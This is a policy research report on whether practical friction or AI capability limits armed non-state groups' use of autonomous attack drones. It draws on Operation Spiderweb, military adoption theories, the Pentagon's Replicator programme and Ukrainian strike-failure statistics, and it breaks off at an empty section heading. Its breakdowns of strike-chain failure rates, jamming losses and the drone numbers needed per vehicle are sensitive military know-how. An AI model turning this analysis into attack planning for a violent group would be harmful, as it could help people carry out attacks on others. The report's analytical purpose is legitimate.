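# Operational Friction and the Use of Autonomous Attack Drones by Non-State Groups

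## The claim, the rival view and the terms they use

Insurgents, drug cartels and terrorist cells have all attacked people with small drones, and the Islamic State did so hundreds of times in Iraq and Syria. In nearly every case a person flew the drone by remote control. Armies and companies are now developing drones that find and attack a target without a pilot, and analysts disagree about what keeps armed groups from using them. Some point to the practical difficulty of getting the equipment, making it work, learning to use it, and keeping it running despite bad weather and enemy interference. Others think that few obstacles remain and that better AI will remove them.

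### Operation Spiderweb

Both sides cite the attack of 1 June 2025, in which the Security Service of Ukraine, the country's domestic intelligence agency, used 117 drones against Russian bomber bases as far away as Siberia. It smuggled the drones into Russia and launched them from trucks parked near the airfields. They were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using an onboard camera, usually straight into the target. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes them as probable adaptations of commercial models, running autopilot software that hobbyists use. Kateryna Bondar's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts their price at $600 to $1,000 each.

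The rest of the operation was a state's work. Vasyl Maliuk, who ran it as head of the Security Service, told journalists that it took one year, six months and nine days, and that his people had to bribe Russian customs agents (Stars and Stripes, 2025). He listed logistics first among the components of the attack in the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*. There was a front company inside Russia, a network of agents, and a team of the service's best pilots. Those pilots had trained for months, according to Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation.

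The operation still nearly failed. One truck driver found the drones but accepted a cover story. Another load caught fire and exploded, killing the driver. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence intelligence company Janes, records that a strike on a fifth base failed because munitions exploded on the way, which may well be the same accident. About 150 drones went into Russia and 117 took off, so roughly a fifth never flew.

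The Security Service says it hit 41 aircraft. Janes compared video with satellite images and could confirm 12 destroyed and two damaged, with eight more possibly damaged. The attack, which had complete surprise and hand-picked pilots, therefore used roughly three to eight drones for every aircraft hit.

AI had a smaller part in Operation Spider Web than some of the coverage suggested. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* says that the drones combined AI with manual control, and that some used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. That is a much more limited use of AI than choosing what to attack. According to Maliuk, each pilot was assigned a particular aircraft to attack, and Janes thinks it likely that the pilots took manual control near the targets. Bondar found no public confirmation that any drone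 carried out an AI-assisted strike autonomously.

### What each side argues

The claim is that operational friction, not AI capability, limits the use of autonomous drones by non-state groups. A non-state group here means any armed organisation or cell that is not a government force, from an insurgency of thousands to one person.

The fullest argument of this kind concerns the U.S. military rather than a non-state group. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight categories and argues that many would remain even if engineers solved the technical problems. Several, such as procurement rules, congressional politics and legal oversight, do not apply to a cartel. Those that do apply are industrial supply, the difficulty of making new systems work with everything else, and the technical limits themselves.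 Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, reports that the best object-detection software small enough to run on a drone performs about 30 percent worse than its laboratory versions. If that is right, the AI itself is also an obstacle to full autonomy, which counts against the claim.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that wars give armed groups tacit knowledge that the internet does not, meaning skill gained through practice and from experienced people. In their assessment, human skill has spread from conflict zones so far, but knowledge of AI has not. In HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms*, the researchers Zachary Kallenborn and John Sullivan grant that a non-state group would find an attack like Spiderweb "quite difficult". Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, a think tank on European security, credits the operation's success to planning,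 creativity and deception more than to advanced hardware.

David Hambling, a London-based writer on military technology, drew the opposite conclusion from the same operation in July 2025. He argued that every element of it relies on commercial hardware and software that anyone can easily get. He accepted that a repeat would be highly ambitious for an extremist group, but thought a smaller version would take far less effort. He also argued that drones that need no pilot would let attackers be elsewhere when the attack happens, and would let one person with no flying skill launch many at once. Horowitz, in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare*, similarly concludes that cheap precision strike is now open to almost any state or militant group. Horowitz is a former Pentagon official who studies why armies are slow to adopt new weapons, so he is very unlikely to have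 overlooked the organisational difficulties.

Both camps agree that the parts are on sale. They disagree about how much it takes to turn those parts into an attack that works, and whether AI is about to make that easier. Hambling himself is surprised that attacks with ordinary camera drones have not been more common. His surprise deserves some weight, because such attacks should be more common if access were all that attackers needed. Attackers may lack the skill, or most may prefer a gun or a car, since, as Kallenborn and Sullivan warn, a novel weapon is not necessarily a better one.

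### Kinds of drone and degrees of autonomy

The word "drone" covers very different machines. Before the war in Ukraine, it mostly meant large aircraft like the American Reaper, which can stay up for long periods and fire missiles. Armed groups mostly use much smaller drones. Camera quadcopters, sold to photographers, hover steadily and are easy to fly. Fighters use them to watch an enemy and sometimes to drop small bombs. First-person-view (FPV) drones are faster and cheaper but harder to fly. Long-range one-way attack drones, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, resemble small propeller aircraft and can travel hundreds of kilometres or more to a fixed target. A loitering munition, such as the American Switchblade, is a purpose-built military drone that searches for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. By Steckler's figures, a Switchblade costs roughly $100,000, while most expendable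 drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

Any of these can have more or less autonomy. The important differences are which decisions the person keeps and what happens when the radio link breaks.

| Degree of autonomy | Who picks the target | Who steers the last stretch | If the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | A person | A person | The attack usually fails |
| Autopilot on a planned route | A person | A person | The drone keeps flying, but has no means of aiming at anything that moves |
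| Terminal guidance | A person | Software | The drone continues to the chosen target |
| Autonomous weapon | Software | Software | Nothing changes |

The Security Service's account of Spiderweb fits the first two rows. Ukrainian companies also sell automatic target recognition, which identifies and classifies objects for the pilot. It belongs between the rows because a person can still make the choice.

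Terminal guidance has reached the battlefield in Ukraine, but as of August 2026 Steckler judged that the vast majority of drones there were far from autonomous, with at least one human pilot behind every system. But the bottom row is no longer hypothetical. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that did so by relying on a map that people had drawn for it.

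The difference between the last two rows matters a good deal for armed groups, because a group that adopts terminal guidance still needs a pilot. Terminal guidance helps in the final seconds, after somebody has flown the drone to the right place and recognised the right target. Good results with it are therefore weak evidence about what a group could do without pilots.

### Friction, bottlenecks and how to test the claim

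Operational friction is everything between owning a technology and using it successfully: supply, assembly, integration with other equipment, training, maintenance, weather, failures in the field and enemy countermeasures. This definition is broad enough that almost any failure counts as friction, so the claim needs a second term before evidence can count against it.

The bottleneck is the step whose improvement would raise overall success the most, given the state of the other steps. An attack succeeds only if every step works. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of their separate chances, P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Perfecting a step with chance p multiplies the total by 1/p, so perfecting the weakest step raises it the most.

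How much autonomous software helps a group depends on its circumstances, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a group gets a working drone into the air 8 times in 10, the radio link holds 3 times in 10 because the enemy is jamming it, the pilot then hits the target 6 times in 10, and the charge works 8 times in 10. The group succeeds about 12 percent of the time. Software that let the drone carry on without the link 9 times in 10 would triple that to 35 percent. Without jamming, the link might hold 95 times in 100. The same group would then succeed 36 percent of the time, and a perfect link would raise that only to 38 percent. A beginner who also faced no jamming, but got a working drone airborne only 1 time in 20, would succeed about 2 percent of the time if the other rates stayed the same. Software that never lost the link and never missed would raise that to 4 percent.

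The steps in a real attack are not independent, since a badly built drone also flies badly. But the example shows why the answer to "is it friction or AI?" depends on the attacker and the target.

Kempkey and colleagues use a wider formula, in which expected harm equals the rate of attempts times the success rate times the severity. Friction can also reduce the rate of attempts. Records of failed flights will understate this effect because they omit people who give up in a workshop or never start.

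Under this definition of a bottleneck, evidence would support the claim if groups gained little from the guidance software available to them but improved greatly after a few weeks with an experienced instructor. It would also support the claim if failures were concentrated in supply, batteries and weather, or if attacks fell when a government cut off components. Evidence would count against the claim if the same crews did far better once they had guidance software, or if people with no flying experience and no teacher carried out successful attacks with autonomous drones.

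The absence of autonomous attacks does not by itself show which explanation is right. It fits the claim, the view that the AI is not yet good enough, and a third possibility that gets less attention, that piloted drones already do what these groups want.

### Why "friction or AI" may be a false choice

Jamming uses radio noise to cut a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation. It counts as friction because it is an enemy countermeasure, but AI is one of the main remedies, since a drone that can finish its attack alone relies much less on a radio link. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. So when jamming defeats a group that lacks such software, both friction and the lack of AI are causes of the failure.

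A rival remedy is for the pilot to control the drone through a long fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Steckler notes that a growing number of drones in Ukraine work this way, which keeps the human in control. Even where AI could remove an obstacle, other methods might too.

The same overlap appears in training. Learning to fly an FPV drone is a form of friction, and a drone that flew itself would remove much of it. But AI guidance also adds friction, because the extra sensors and processors add weight and use power, and someone has to integrate them with the rest of the aircraft.

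Even if a drone has no AI on board, a chatbot that answers technical questions might reduce the friction of assembly or planning. Researchers call this uplift, the improvement in what a person can do because an AI system helped. Kempkey and colleagues think AI-assisted planning will probably increase both the number of attempted attacks and their success rate, while physical barriers to carrying out an attack limit the severity of the results. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier, but does not expect it to transform terrorism overnight.

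The more useful question is which step holds back a particular kind of group at a particular time, and whether the group is more likely to overcome it with AI or by some other means.

### Three kinds of user

Large insurgencies have people, money and often territory where they can practise, so they can afford to lose drones while they learn. In *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters investigation, Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026) count 187 drone attacks since 2023 by JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel. They also report that a spokesman for the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group in Mali, said Ukrainians gave its members a 30-day course in 2023. Ukraine rejects accusations that it supports armed groups in the region. The spokesman said the separatists first used one-way attack drones about ten months after the course. They may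 have spent that time obtaining drones, practising or just waiting for a suitable battle. Groups like these fight armies that may jam their drones, so guidance software could be very useful to them.

Groups with a state sponsor can skip much of the early work. Kallenborn and Sullivan recount that the Iran-backed Houthis in Yemen launched at least 18 one-way attack drones and three missiles at American ships in one day in January 2024. Such a group is limited more by what its sponsor will supply, what gets through interception at sea or at borders, and how good the target's defences are. If it acquires autonomous weapons, it may well receive them finished, in which case its own engineers' understanding of AI would matter little. This class overlaps with the previous one, because a month's training from foreigners is a kind of sponsorship.

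Lone attackers and small cells have the fewest resources. They seldom have anywhere to test a weapon or anyone to ask for advice, and each purchase or trial flight could alert the police. They are also less likely than an insurgency to face an army's jammers, so AI's resistance to jamming, its main benefit in Ukraine, matters less to them than it does there, while the prospect of not needing a trained pilot matters more. But AI piloting helps only those who already have a working drone and weapon. The Security Service of Ukraine lost a truckload of drones on the road and still struck four airbases, whereas a cell with a single drone cannot afford to lose it.

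## What theories of military adoption predict

The debate over drones is part of an older debate about why some armies and armed groups adopt a new weapon and others don't. Michael Horowitz, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, and Jeffrey Ding have each argued that acquiring a technology is only part of adopting it, and often the easier part. Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism, thinks cheap civilian technologies spread to violent groups much more readily than those arguments suggest.

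### Money and organisation

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), is that a state or armed group needs both the money to buy or build a military innovation and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. An aircraft carrier requires a great deal of both, so few countries have one. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group has to reorganise itself around people who die in their first attack. The theory therefore predicts that only flexible groups will adopt it.

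Horowitz tested this on 233 terrorist groups, using a group's age as his measure of rigidity, and found that older groups were less likely to adopt suicide attacks. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object that he mismeasured age by subtracting each group's founding year from 2006. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year therefore counted as 23 years old. His result may mean only that groups founded later used the tactic more. Of the 41 groups in his data that adopted it, 18 formed after 11 September 2001, and some of those may have formed with suicide attacks already in mind.

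Gilli and Gilli also object that Horowitz assumed every group had a reason to want suicide attacks, so his analysis treats any group that did not use them as unable to adopt them. They added a measure of the enemy's armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers, because groups facing stronger armies have more reason to try something new. With this measure included, Horowitz's age measure had no significant effect in seven of their nine statistical models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so armoured vehicles are a poor measure of a group's reason to adopt suicide attacks. Gilli and Gilli concede that the measure is imperfect. But they are right that a list of groups without a weapon mixes those that could not get it with those that did not want it. This objection matters more for drones than the previous one because every count of autonomous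 drone attacks has the same problem.

The Taliban stopped using drones even after overcoming the obstacles to adopting them. According to Kunertova's *Embracing Drone Diversity* (2025), they used small drones against Afghan government forces, then disbanded their drone unit after retaking power in 2021. Drones may suit insurgents better than governments, but Kunertova gives more weight to practical reasons, including open rural terrain and the availability of cheaper weapons such as roadside bombs.

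### The support behind a drone

Despite their doubts about the suicide-bombing study, the Gillis applied Horowitz's ideas to drones. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), they challenge the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily in a globalised economy. Even if advanced components were cheap and easy to get, they argue, drone warfare would still require industrial capacity, infrastructure and organisation. A large drone like the Reaper needs satellite links, runways, ground crews and analysts to interpret the video.

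Gilli and Gilli write in *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016) that the support drones need is extremely difficult, expensive and slow to develop. They add that the drones of the time were vulnerable even to rifle fire and off-the-shelf software. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, they conclude that drones are unlikely to redistribute military power between states.

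The point about rifle fire is now weaker for small drones. Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 drones a day, by Steckler's figures, and a force that can lose so many does not need each one to survive. The point about support has held up better. Kunertova notes that some FPV crews work with a second drone for reconnaissance, and Steckler describes a front line so crowded that drones suffer from friendly fire and interference from their own side's equipment. Drones need little support for a single attack on a fixed, undefended target but a lot for a campaign against an army that moves and jams their signals.

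### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Ding (2024), a political scientist at George Washington University, similarly argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* that a country gains power from a major technology more by spreading it through its industries than by inventing it first. The United States overtook Britain in productivity before the First World War without making the most sophisticated machinery, because American firms used machine tools in almost every industry. By 1907 it had more than twice as much machine power per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) calls a state's ability to spread and adopt innovations its "diffusion capacity".

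*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extends the idea to militaries. It covers general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, can be used almost everywhere, and deliver their full benefits only when other things change around them. Electricity is its main case. A factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy, and the big gains came once each machine had its own motor. Similarly, the U.S. Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

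Ding and Dafoe contrast this with the submarine, a narrower technology that spread quickly. The U.S. Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. But thirteen years is not much less than the fifteen that naval radio took. Electrification as a whole took far longer, from the 1870s to the Second World War. This distinction is important for armed groups because they need only one application to work and don't have to transform themselves.

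A slow adopter of a technology can also be the first to use it for a particular purpose. In 1904 the Russian military pioneered jamming in combat by targeting Japanese battleships' radios, although Russia's weak electrical industry kept it from exploiting electricity as fully as Britain did. Similarly, a non-state group might carry out an early autonomous attack but be unable to repeat it regularly.

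Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz about how fast AI will spread among armies. In 2018 Horowitz suggested that AI will probably spread faster and narrow the gaps between armies if civilian companies lead its development and military algorithms resemble civilian ones. Ding and Dafoe compare AI to electricity, which an army does not adopt by buying one dynamo, and argue that armies with a strong civilian industry behind them will gain the most. The disagreement is limited, because Horowitz offered his view as one scenario and allowed that the most important military uses might come only from military research, or that the cost of computing might exclude most countries.

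### Technologies that anyone can buy

In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin distinguishes closed technological revolutions, in which scientific and military elites control access to things like nuclear weapons and radar, from open ones, in which the public can buy new technologies and adapt them. Dynamite came from an open revolution, and she thinks digital technologies belong to another. These technologies let individuals and small groups mobilise supporters, strike at a distance and combine complex systems, all of which used to require a national army.

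Cronin's evidence on dynamite comes from the locations of 1,291 bombings. The vast majority happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to Hammes (2020) in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of her book *Power to the People*. This pattern would be expected if access determined use. But factories and bombings may both have clustered around industrial cities, so the distances alone are weak evidence that it did.

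The Soviet Union adopted the Kalashnikov rifle in 1948 and at first kept it even from allies, as Boyd Brown recounts in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book. The rifle spread around the world only after Soviet leaders began exporting it and factories opened in countries such as China and Egypt. States can therefore turn a closed weapon into an open one. Similarly, the Houthis use copies or variants of Iranian drones built with inexpensive commercial parts, according to Kunertova.

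Cronin uses these cases to list what violent groups look for in a new weapon. It should be accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to transport, easy to conceal and effective. It also helps if the weapon is useful in many settings, combines well with other new technologies, has symbolic force and can be used in unexpected ways.

In the roundtable, Deborah Avant notes that nearly all of these traits also make a technology useful for peaceful purposes. A forecast based on the list will therefore include many technologies that never become important weapons. She also asks why Cronin chose these two weapons. Cronin answers that she wanted to explain the two that had an outsized effect, and that she also examined explosives that failed to catch on, such as guncotton and gelignite. This is a reasonable defence, but a theory built mainly on two famous successes will still tend to make access look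 decisive.

Cronin is more cautious about artificial intelligence than her theory might suggest. According to Jennifer Spindel's review in the same roundtable, Cronin thinks non-state groups are unlikely to obtain or adopt it in full, though she expects them to use both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. She also observes that insurgents have historically ignored the most advanced technology and found unexpected uses for common technology. Yet Hammes also cites her point that every component of an autonomous killer drone was already on sale in 2020. Six years later, armed groups still fly almost all their drones by hand. The availability of parts is evidently not enough for these groups to adopt autonomous drones, unless they have had no use for the software.

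### Where small drones fit

Price and availability fit Cronin's theory best. Kunertova estimates that an FPV drone in Ukraine costs less than $500, which is less than a basic American mortar round. A camera quadcopter also meets Cronin's criterion of simplicity, because it comes with software that keeps it steady. FPV drones do not meet that criterion, since Ukrainian soldiers say, according to Steckler, that a new pilot needs roughly three months to become even minimally effective. This training requirement fits Horowitz's theory, because a group has to find suitable recruits and spare them for training. Scouting, repairs and managing radio frequencies are small-scale versions of the support that the Gillis describe.

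Ding's work is the hardest to apply, because it concerns national economies over decades. Its most relevant idea is that users depend on an industrial base. An armed group has none, but it can rely on China's for as long as it can get parts. By Steckler's figures, China supplies over 80 percent of the world's commercial drones.

Autonomy would make a drone more attractive by Cronin's criteria, but under Horowitz's theory it would raise the organisational demands on any group that had to install the software itself. A group that got a finished product from a company or a sponsor would avoid most of those demands, so the two theories disagree mainly about groups that do their own engineering.

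### Replicator and the eight barriers

The U.S. military's experience suggests that money and access to AI are not enough to field autonomous drones in quantity. The United States appropriated roughly $1 trillion for defence in 2026, the highest amount on record, and is home to many of the leading AI companies. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative, promising autonomous systems "at a scale of multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblade loitering munitions, according to Steckler.

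Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key cause. To save time, the programme's leaders had chosen not to give it its own budget line. Its money came through the armed services, which then required the programme to use existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the drones, and its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Separate offices managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. A depleted industrial base also limited output, and the Pentagon issued no new doctrine on how units should use the drones they received.

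Steckler lists eight barriers, including bureaucracy. The first is technical, because an autonomous drone has to recognise objects and navigate with whatever computer it can carry. Another is cultural inertia. In Iraq in 2006, pairing Apache helicopters with drones raised their mission success rate from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent, according to the commander involved. The Army still treated drones as accessories to helicopters. From 2014 it paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone, and it kept the programme until 2025 even though units had begun deploying without their Shadows.

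One political obstacle is that congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, to pay for one better suited to jamming. Another obstacle, an industrial one, is the price of avoiding Chinese components, which the United States restricts in weapons. One manufacturer told Steckler that avoiding them makes building drones there "literally 100 times more expensive". Testing and evaluation can also take years. The Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, flew about a year after its 2012 contract, but the Navy could not use it operationally until 2019.

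Integration is the work of fitting a new system into a unit and training people to use and trust it. The Shadow drone, for example, launched too slowly and tolerated too little wind and rain to keep up with the Apache helicopters. The last barrier is oversight, the human approvals a mission needs. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

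Replicator is good evidence for Horowitz's theory, because the Pentagon had the money but lacked the organisation. It also fits Ding's, because the United States leads in AI research but struggled to put the results to use. It is weak evidence about whether the AI was ready, because contracts, factories and poor selection would have held the programme back even if the software had been perfect.

The same military has also moved quickly. In summer 2025, SpektreWorks, which has perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone reverse-engineered from the Iranian Shahed. Steckler reports that it was flying in combat less than a year later. A small firm copying a proven design resembles an armed group more than Replicator does, though few armed groups have $30 million and none has a government's permission to practise.

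### Which barriers bind a non-state group

Steckler did not apply his list to armed groups, so the sorting in the table is this report's analysis. It draws on his expectation that in a total war, political and bureaucratic barriers would fall early, while component shortages and the hardest technical problems would remain.

| Barrier | Does it bind a non-state group? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Yes | Small drones limit everyone's software, though a fixed, undefended target demands less of it |
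| Industrial challenges | Yes, in another form | A group needs far fewer drones and can use Chinese parts, but it has to obtain them despite customs checks and export controls |
| Integration complexities | Yes | Somebody has to make the system work and train others to use it, often without experienced engineers |
| Cultural inertia | Sometimes | Commanders may prefer guns and bombs they trust, but a young group may change quickly |
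| Testing and evaluation | Formal testing mostly does not | No law requires it, but a group that skips it may discover faults during an attack |
| Bureaucratic processes | Mostly not | Small groups have no procurement offices, although large insurgencies may have something similar |
| Political obstacles | Mostly not | No legislature controls the budget, but a sponsor's politics can matter a great deal |
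| Oversight constraints | Mostly not | Few groups require legal approval for a strike, though leaders may want to control who is killed |

Ukraine provides a rough check on this, because the war has already weakened many of the barriers in the lower half of the table. Approval of a new unmanned system used to take one to two years and can now take as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". Senior Ukrainian leaders who had resisted FPV drones gave way under demand from the front line. Yet Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, because people outperform the available autonomous systems.

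That result supports the sorting, but it weakens the claim that friction alone explains the lack of autonomous attacks. Some barriers remain even without bureaucracy, including the limits of AI on small computers. However, Ukraine is an unusually hard test, with heavy jamming and an enemy that uses smoke and decoys, so software that fails there might still be good enough elsewhere.

An armed group escapes the Pentagon's rules but would have to replace its test ranges, maintenance crews and schools, so escaping the rules does not make the group better placed than the Pentagon. It also faces obstacles that a list written for the U.S. military omits because only illegal groups face them. The main one is the risk of discovery by the police. A group that holds territory, as the Islamic State did when it built its drone programme, can partly avoid this risk. For a small cell in a well-policed country,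 the need for secrecy may be a greater obstacle than any of the eight on the list.

### What theory cannot settle

None of these theories measures how large each obstacle is. Horowitz's theory has no unit for organisational change, and researchers disagree about whether age or size is the better proxy. Cronin lists ten traits but does not weight them, so the list cannot be used to score a weapon that is cheap and effective but hard to fly. Steckler judges some barriers harder to overcome than others, but does not estimate how many more drones would reach their targets if one were removed, an estimate needed to identify the bottleneck.

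How quickly obstacles will disappear is even harder to predict. Naval radio took about fifteen years and LUCAS took less than one. Ding expects AI to spread through economies over decades, but his estimate concerns thousands of firms changing how they work, so it is a poor guide to how long a group would wait for one product. Obstacles can also disappear abruptly. A group's engineers might fail for years to integrate the software into a drone, then no longer need to because somebody starts selling a drone with it already installed.

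The obstacles to using drones can also grow over time. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, place drones within an enduring competition between hiders and finders in air warfare. A group that masters one generation of drones may have to learn again once defenders adapt. Only records of particular drones, crews and failures can show how often that happens and which step fails first.

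## Why drones fail: records from Ukrainian units

Ukrainian drone crews launch thousands of attacks a day, and some crews record how each attack ended. These records are the most detailed public evidence of the steps at which small-drone attacks fail. They come from a war between two armies, where attacks are harder than most of what non-state groups attempt, but any attacker has to complete the same steps.

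### The strike chain

An attack's strike chain is the series of steps from a usable drone to a detonation on target. The chance of completing the chain is the product of the steps' success rates, each best measured only on the attempts that got through the earlier steps. If 80 of 100 drones take off and 40 of those 80 reach the target, the second step succeeds half the time, and 0.8 × 0.5 gives the 40 percent that got through both.

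Measured this way, the product is correct even when the steps affect each other. Independence matters only for predictions, such as what would happen if every drone took off. That prediction assumes that the 20 drones that stayed on the ground would have flown as well as the rest, but a drone with one fault may well have others.

A mission's overall success rate can never be higher than that of its weakest step. If jamming lets only 30 drones in 100 through, better pilots and explosives cannot raise the success rate above 30 percent. But missions can also fail often when no step is obviously weak. A mission with ten steps that each work 95 percent of the time succeeds only 60 percent of the time, and perfecting any one step raises that to just 63 percent.

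### A model of attacks on armoured vehicles

Borsari (2026), in *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions*, applies this reasoning to attacks on armoured vehicles. He estimates lethality, the chance that a single drone disables its target. This is lower than the chance of hitting the target, because some hits do little damage. In his first scenario, the vehicle has no defences against drones. In his second, it has extra protection, and the defending force jams drones and shoots them down.

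| | FPV drone | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Hits an undefended vehicle | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Disables an undefended vehicle | 0.50 | about 0.80 |
| Disables a defended vehicle | 0.19 | 0.47 |

Defences reduce the FPV drone's lethality by about 60 percent and the loitering munition's by about 40 percent. (The article at one point says FPV drones disable almost two in five defended vehicles, but its calculations use 0.19.) Even without defences, half of FPV attacks fail. Of every 100 drones, 28 miss and 22 hit without disabling the vehicle.

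The inputs are Borsari's own estimates, which he calls notional and drew from interviews, combat footage and other public information. He also simulated campaigns of 1,000 attacks each. Against a well-defended enemy, FPV drones disabled about 140 vehicles in a bad campaign and 244 in a good one. These simulations show how much results might vary if his estimates are right, but they don't test the estimates.

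The 0.19 success rate appears too high for the hardest targets. Ukrainian special operators showed him data in which it took an average of 10 to 15 FPV drones to disable a heavily protected vehicle, rather than the roughly five expected at 0.19. That implies a success rate of 7 to 10 percent per drone.

Borsari also estimates how many drones an army would need to disable 450 defended vehicles if the drones performed poorly. It would need about 3,200 FPV drones, costing €3.2 million, or about 1,000 loitering munitions, costing €36 million. The FPV drones are much cheaper, but they need about three times as many flights, and each one in the air usually needs its own pilot. He concludes that numbers make up for low reliability only when a force has plenty of pilots and steady resupply. A small cell would have neither, though a large insurgency might have both for a while.

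### One team's log

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports flight statistics from a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, recorded them while volunteering on the team for six months in 2024 and 2025. The drone hit the intended target and detonated in 43 percent of sorties. In about 10 percent, it hit the target but the charge did not go off. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent. Interference from other drones ended at least 3 percent, and unannounced jamming by the Ukrainian side ended about 3 percent more.

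If these categories do not overlap, about 10 percent of sorties failed for other reasons. Jajcay mentions batteries that died in flight, pilots who missed or flew into trees, and hills or buildings that blocked the radio signal. A quarter of the team's drones also had faults that kept them from taking off, and the crew usually discovered these while preparing to launch.

Together these figures make a four-step chain:

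0.75 × 0.69 × 0.77 × 0.81 ≈ 0.32

These are, in order, the chances that a drone takes off, that enemy jamming does not bring it down, that it then hits the target, and that its charge detonates. So about 32 of every 100 drones supplied to the team made a successful strike. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the crew could sometimes repair a faulty drone in the field.

The table shows what would have happened if the team had been able to remove one or more causes of failure.

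| Cause removed | Successful strikes per 100 sorties | Successful strikes per 100 drones supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 32 |
| Take-off faults | 43 | 43 |
| Detonation failures | 53 | 40 |
| Enemy jamming | 62 | 47 |
| Take-off faults and detonation failures | 53 | 53 |
| Enemy jamming and detonation failures | 77 | 58 |
| All three | 77 | 77 |

Removing enemy jamming would have raised successful strikes from 43 to about 62 per 100 sorties, more than removing any other single cause of failure. AI guidance can ease this problem, and Ukrainian crews have begun to use it for that. Better AI could therefore have reduced this team's largest source of operational friction, which is evidence against the claim that friction, rather than AI capability, holds attackers back.

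However, jamming led by a small margin, and its lead depends on how one divides the steps. Take-off faults and detonation failures are both problems of build quality. Fixing both would have raised successful strikes per 100 drones supplied from 32 to 53, while removing enemy jamming would have raised them to 47. Removing interference and the Ukrainians' own jamming as well would have raised them to 51. Better manufacturing would therefore have helped this team about as much as removing all the radio problems that Jajcay counted.

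The figure of 62 assumes that the jammed sorties would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, 43 of 69. This may be too generous, because an enemy is likely to put its jammers near the things it most wants to protect. Guidance software that works only over the last stretch of the flight also could not save a drone that lost its link earlier. Jajcay thinks that, even without such software, fewer drones would have been lost if commanders had not sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly active.

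A bigger complication is that the team sometimes declined a request because it knew the attack would fail. Including these missions lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent, which implies that the team declined roughly 30 to 53 percent of requests. Jajcay gives weather, technical problems and electronic interference as reasons but does not say how common each was. Jamming brought down 31 percent of the sorties that flew, or 14 to 22 percent of all requests. If the team declined most of these missions because of weather, weather may have prevented more strikes than jamming did, and guidance software would not have made those strikes possible.

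The team's targets may also have been easier than usual. Most of its sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. Jajcay estimates that fewer than one mission in ten achieved a precision strike that no other weapon could have made. A team that had to find and hit fresh, moving targets would probably have done worse than 43 percent.

Finally, the log is already old by the standards of this war. Jajcay's team relied on unencrypted analogue radio. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes a shift since then to digital links that are harder to disrupt, fibre-optic cables, and terminal guidance. Jammers have changed too, so it is hard to say whether a similar team would lose more or fewer drones to jamming today.

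### What other units report

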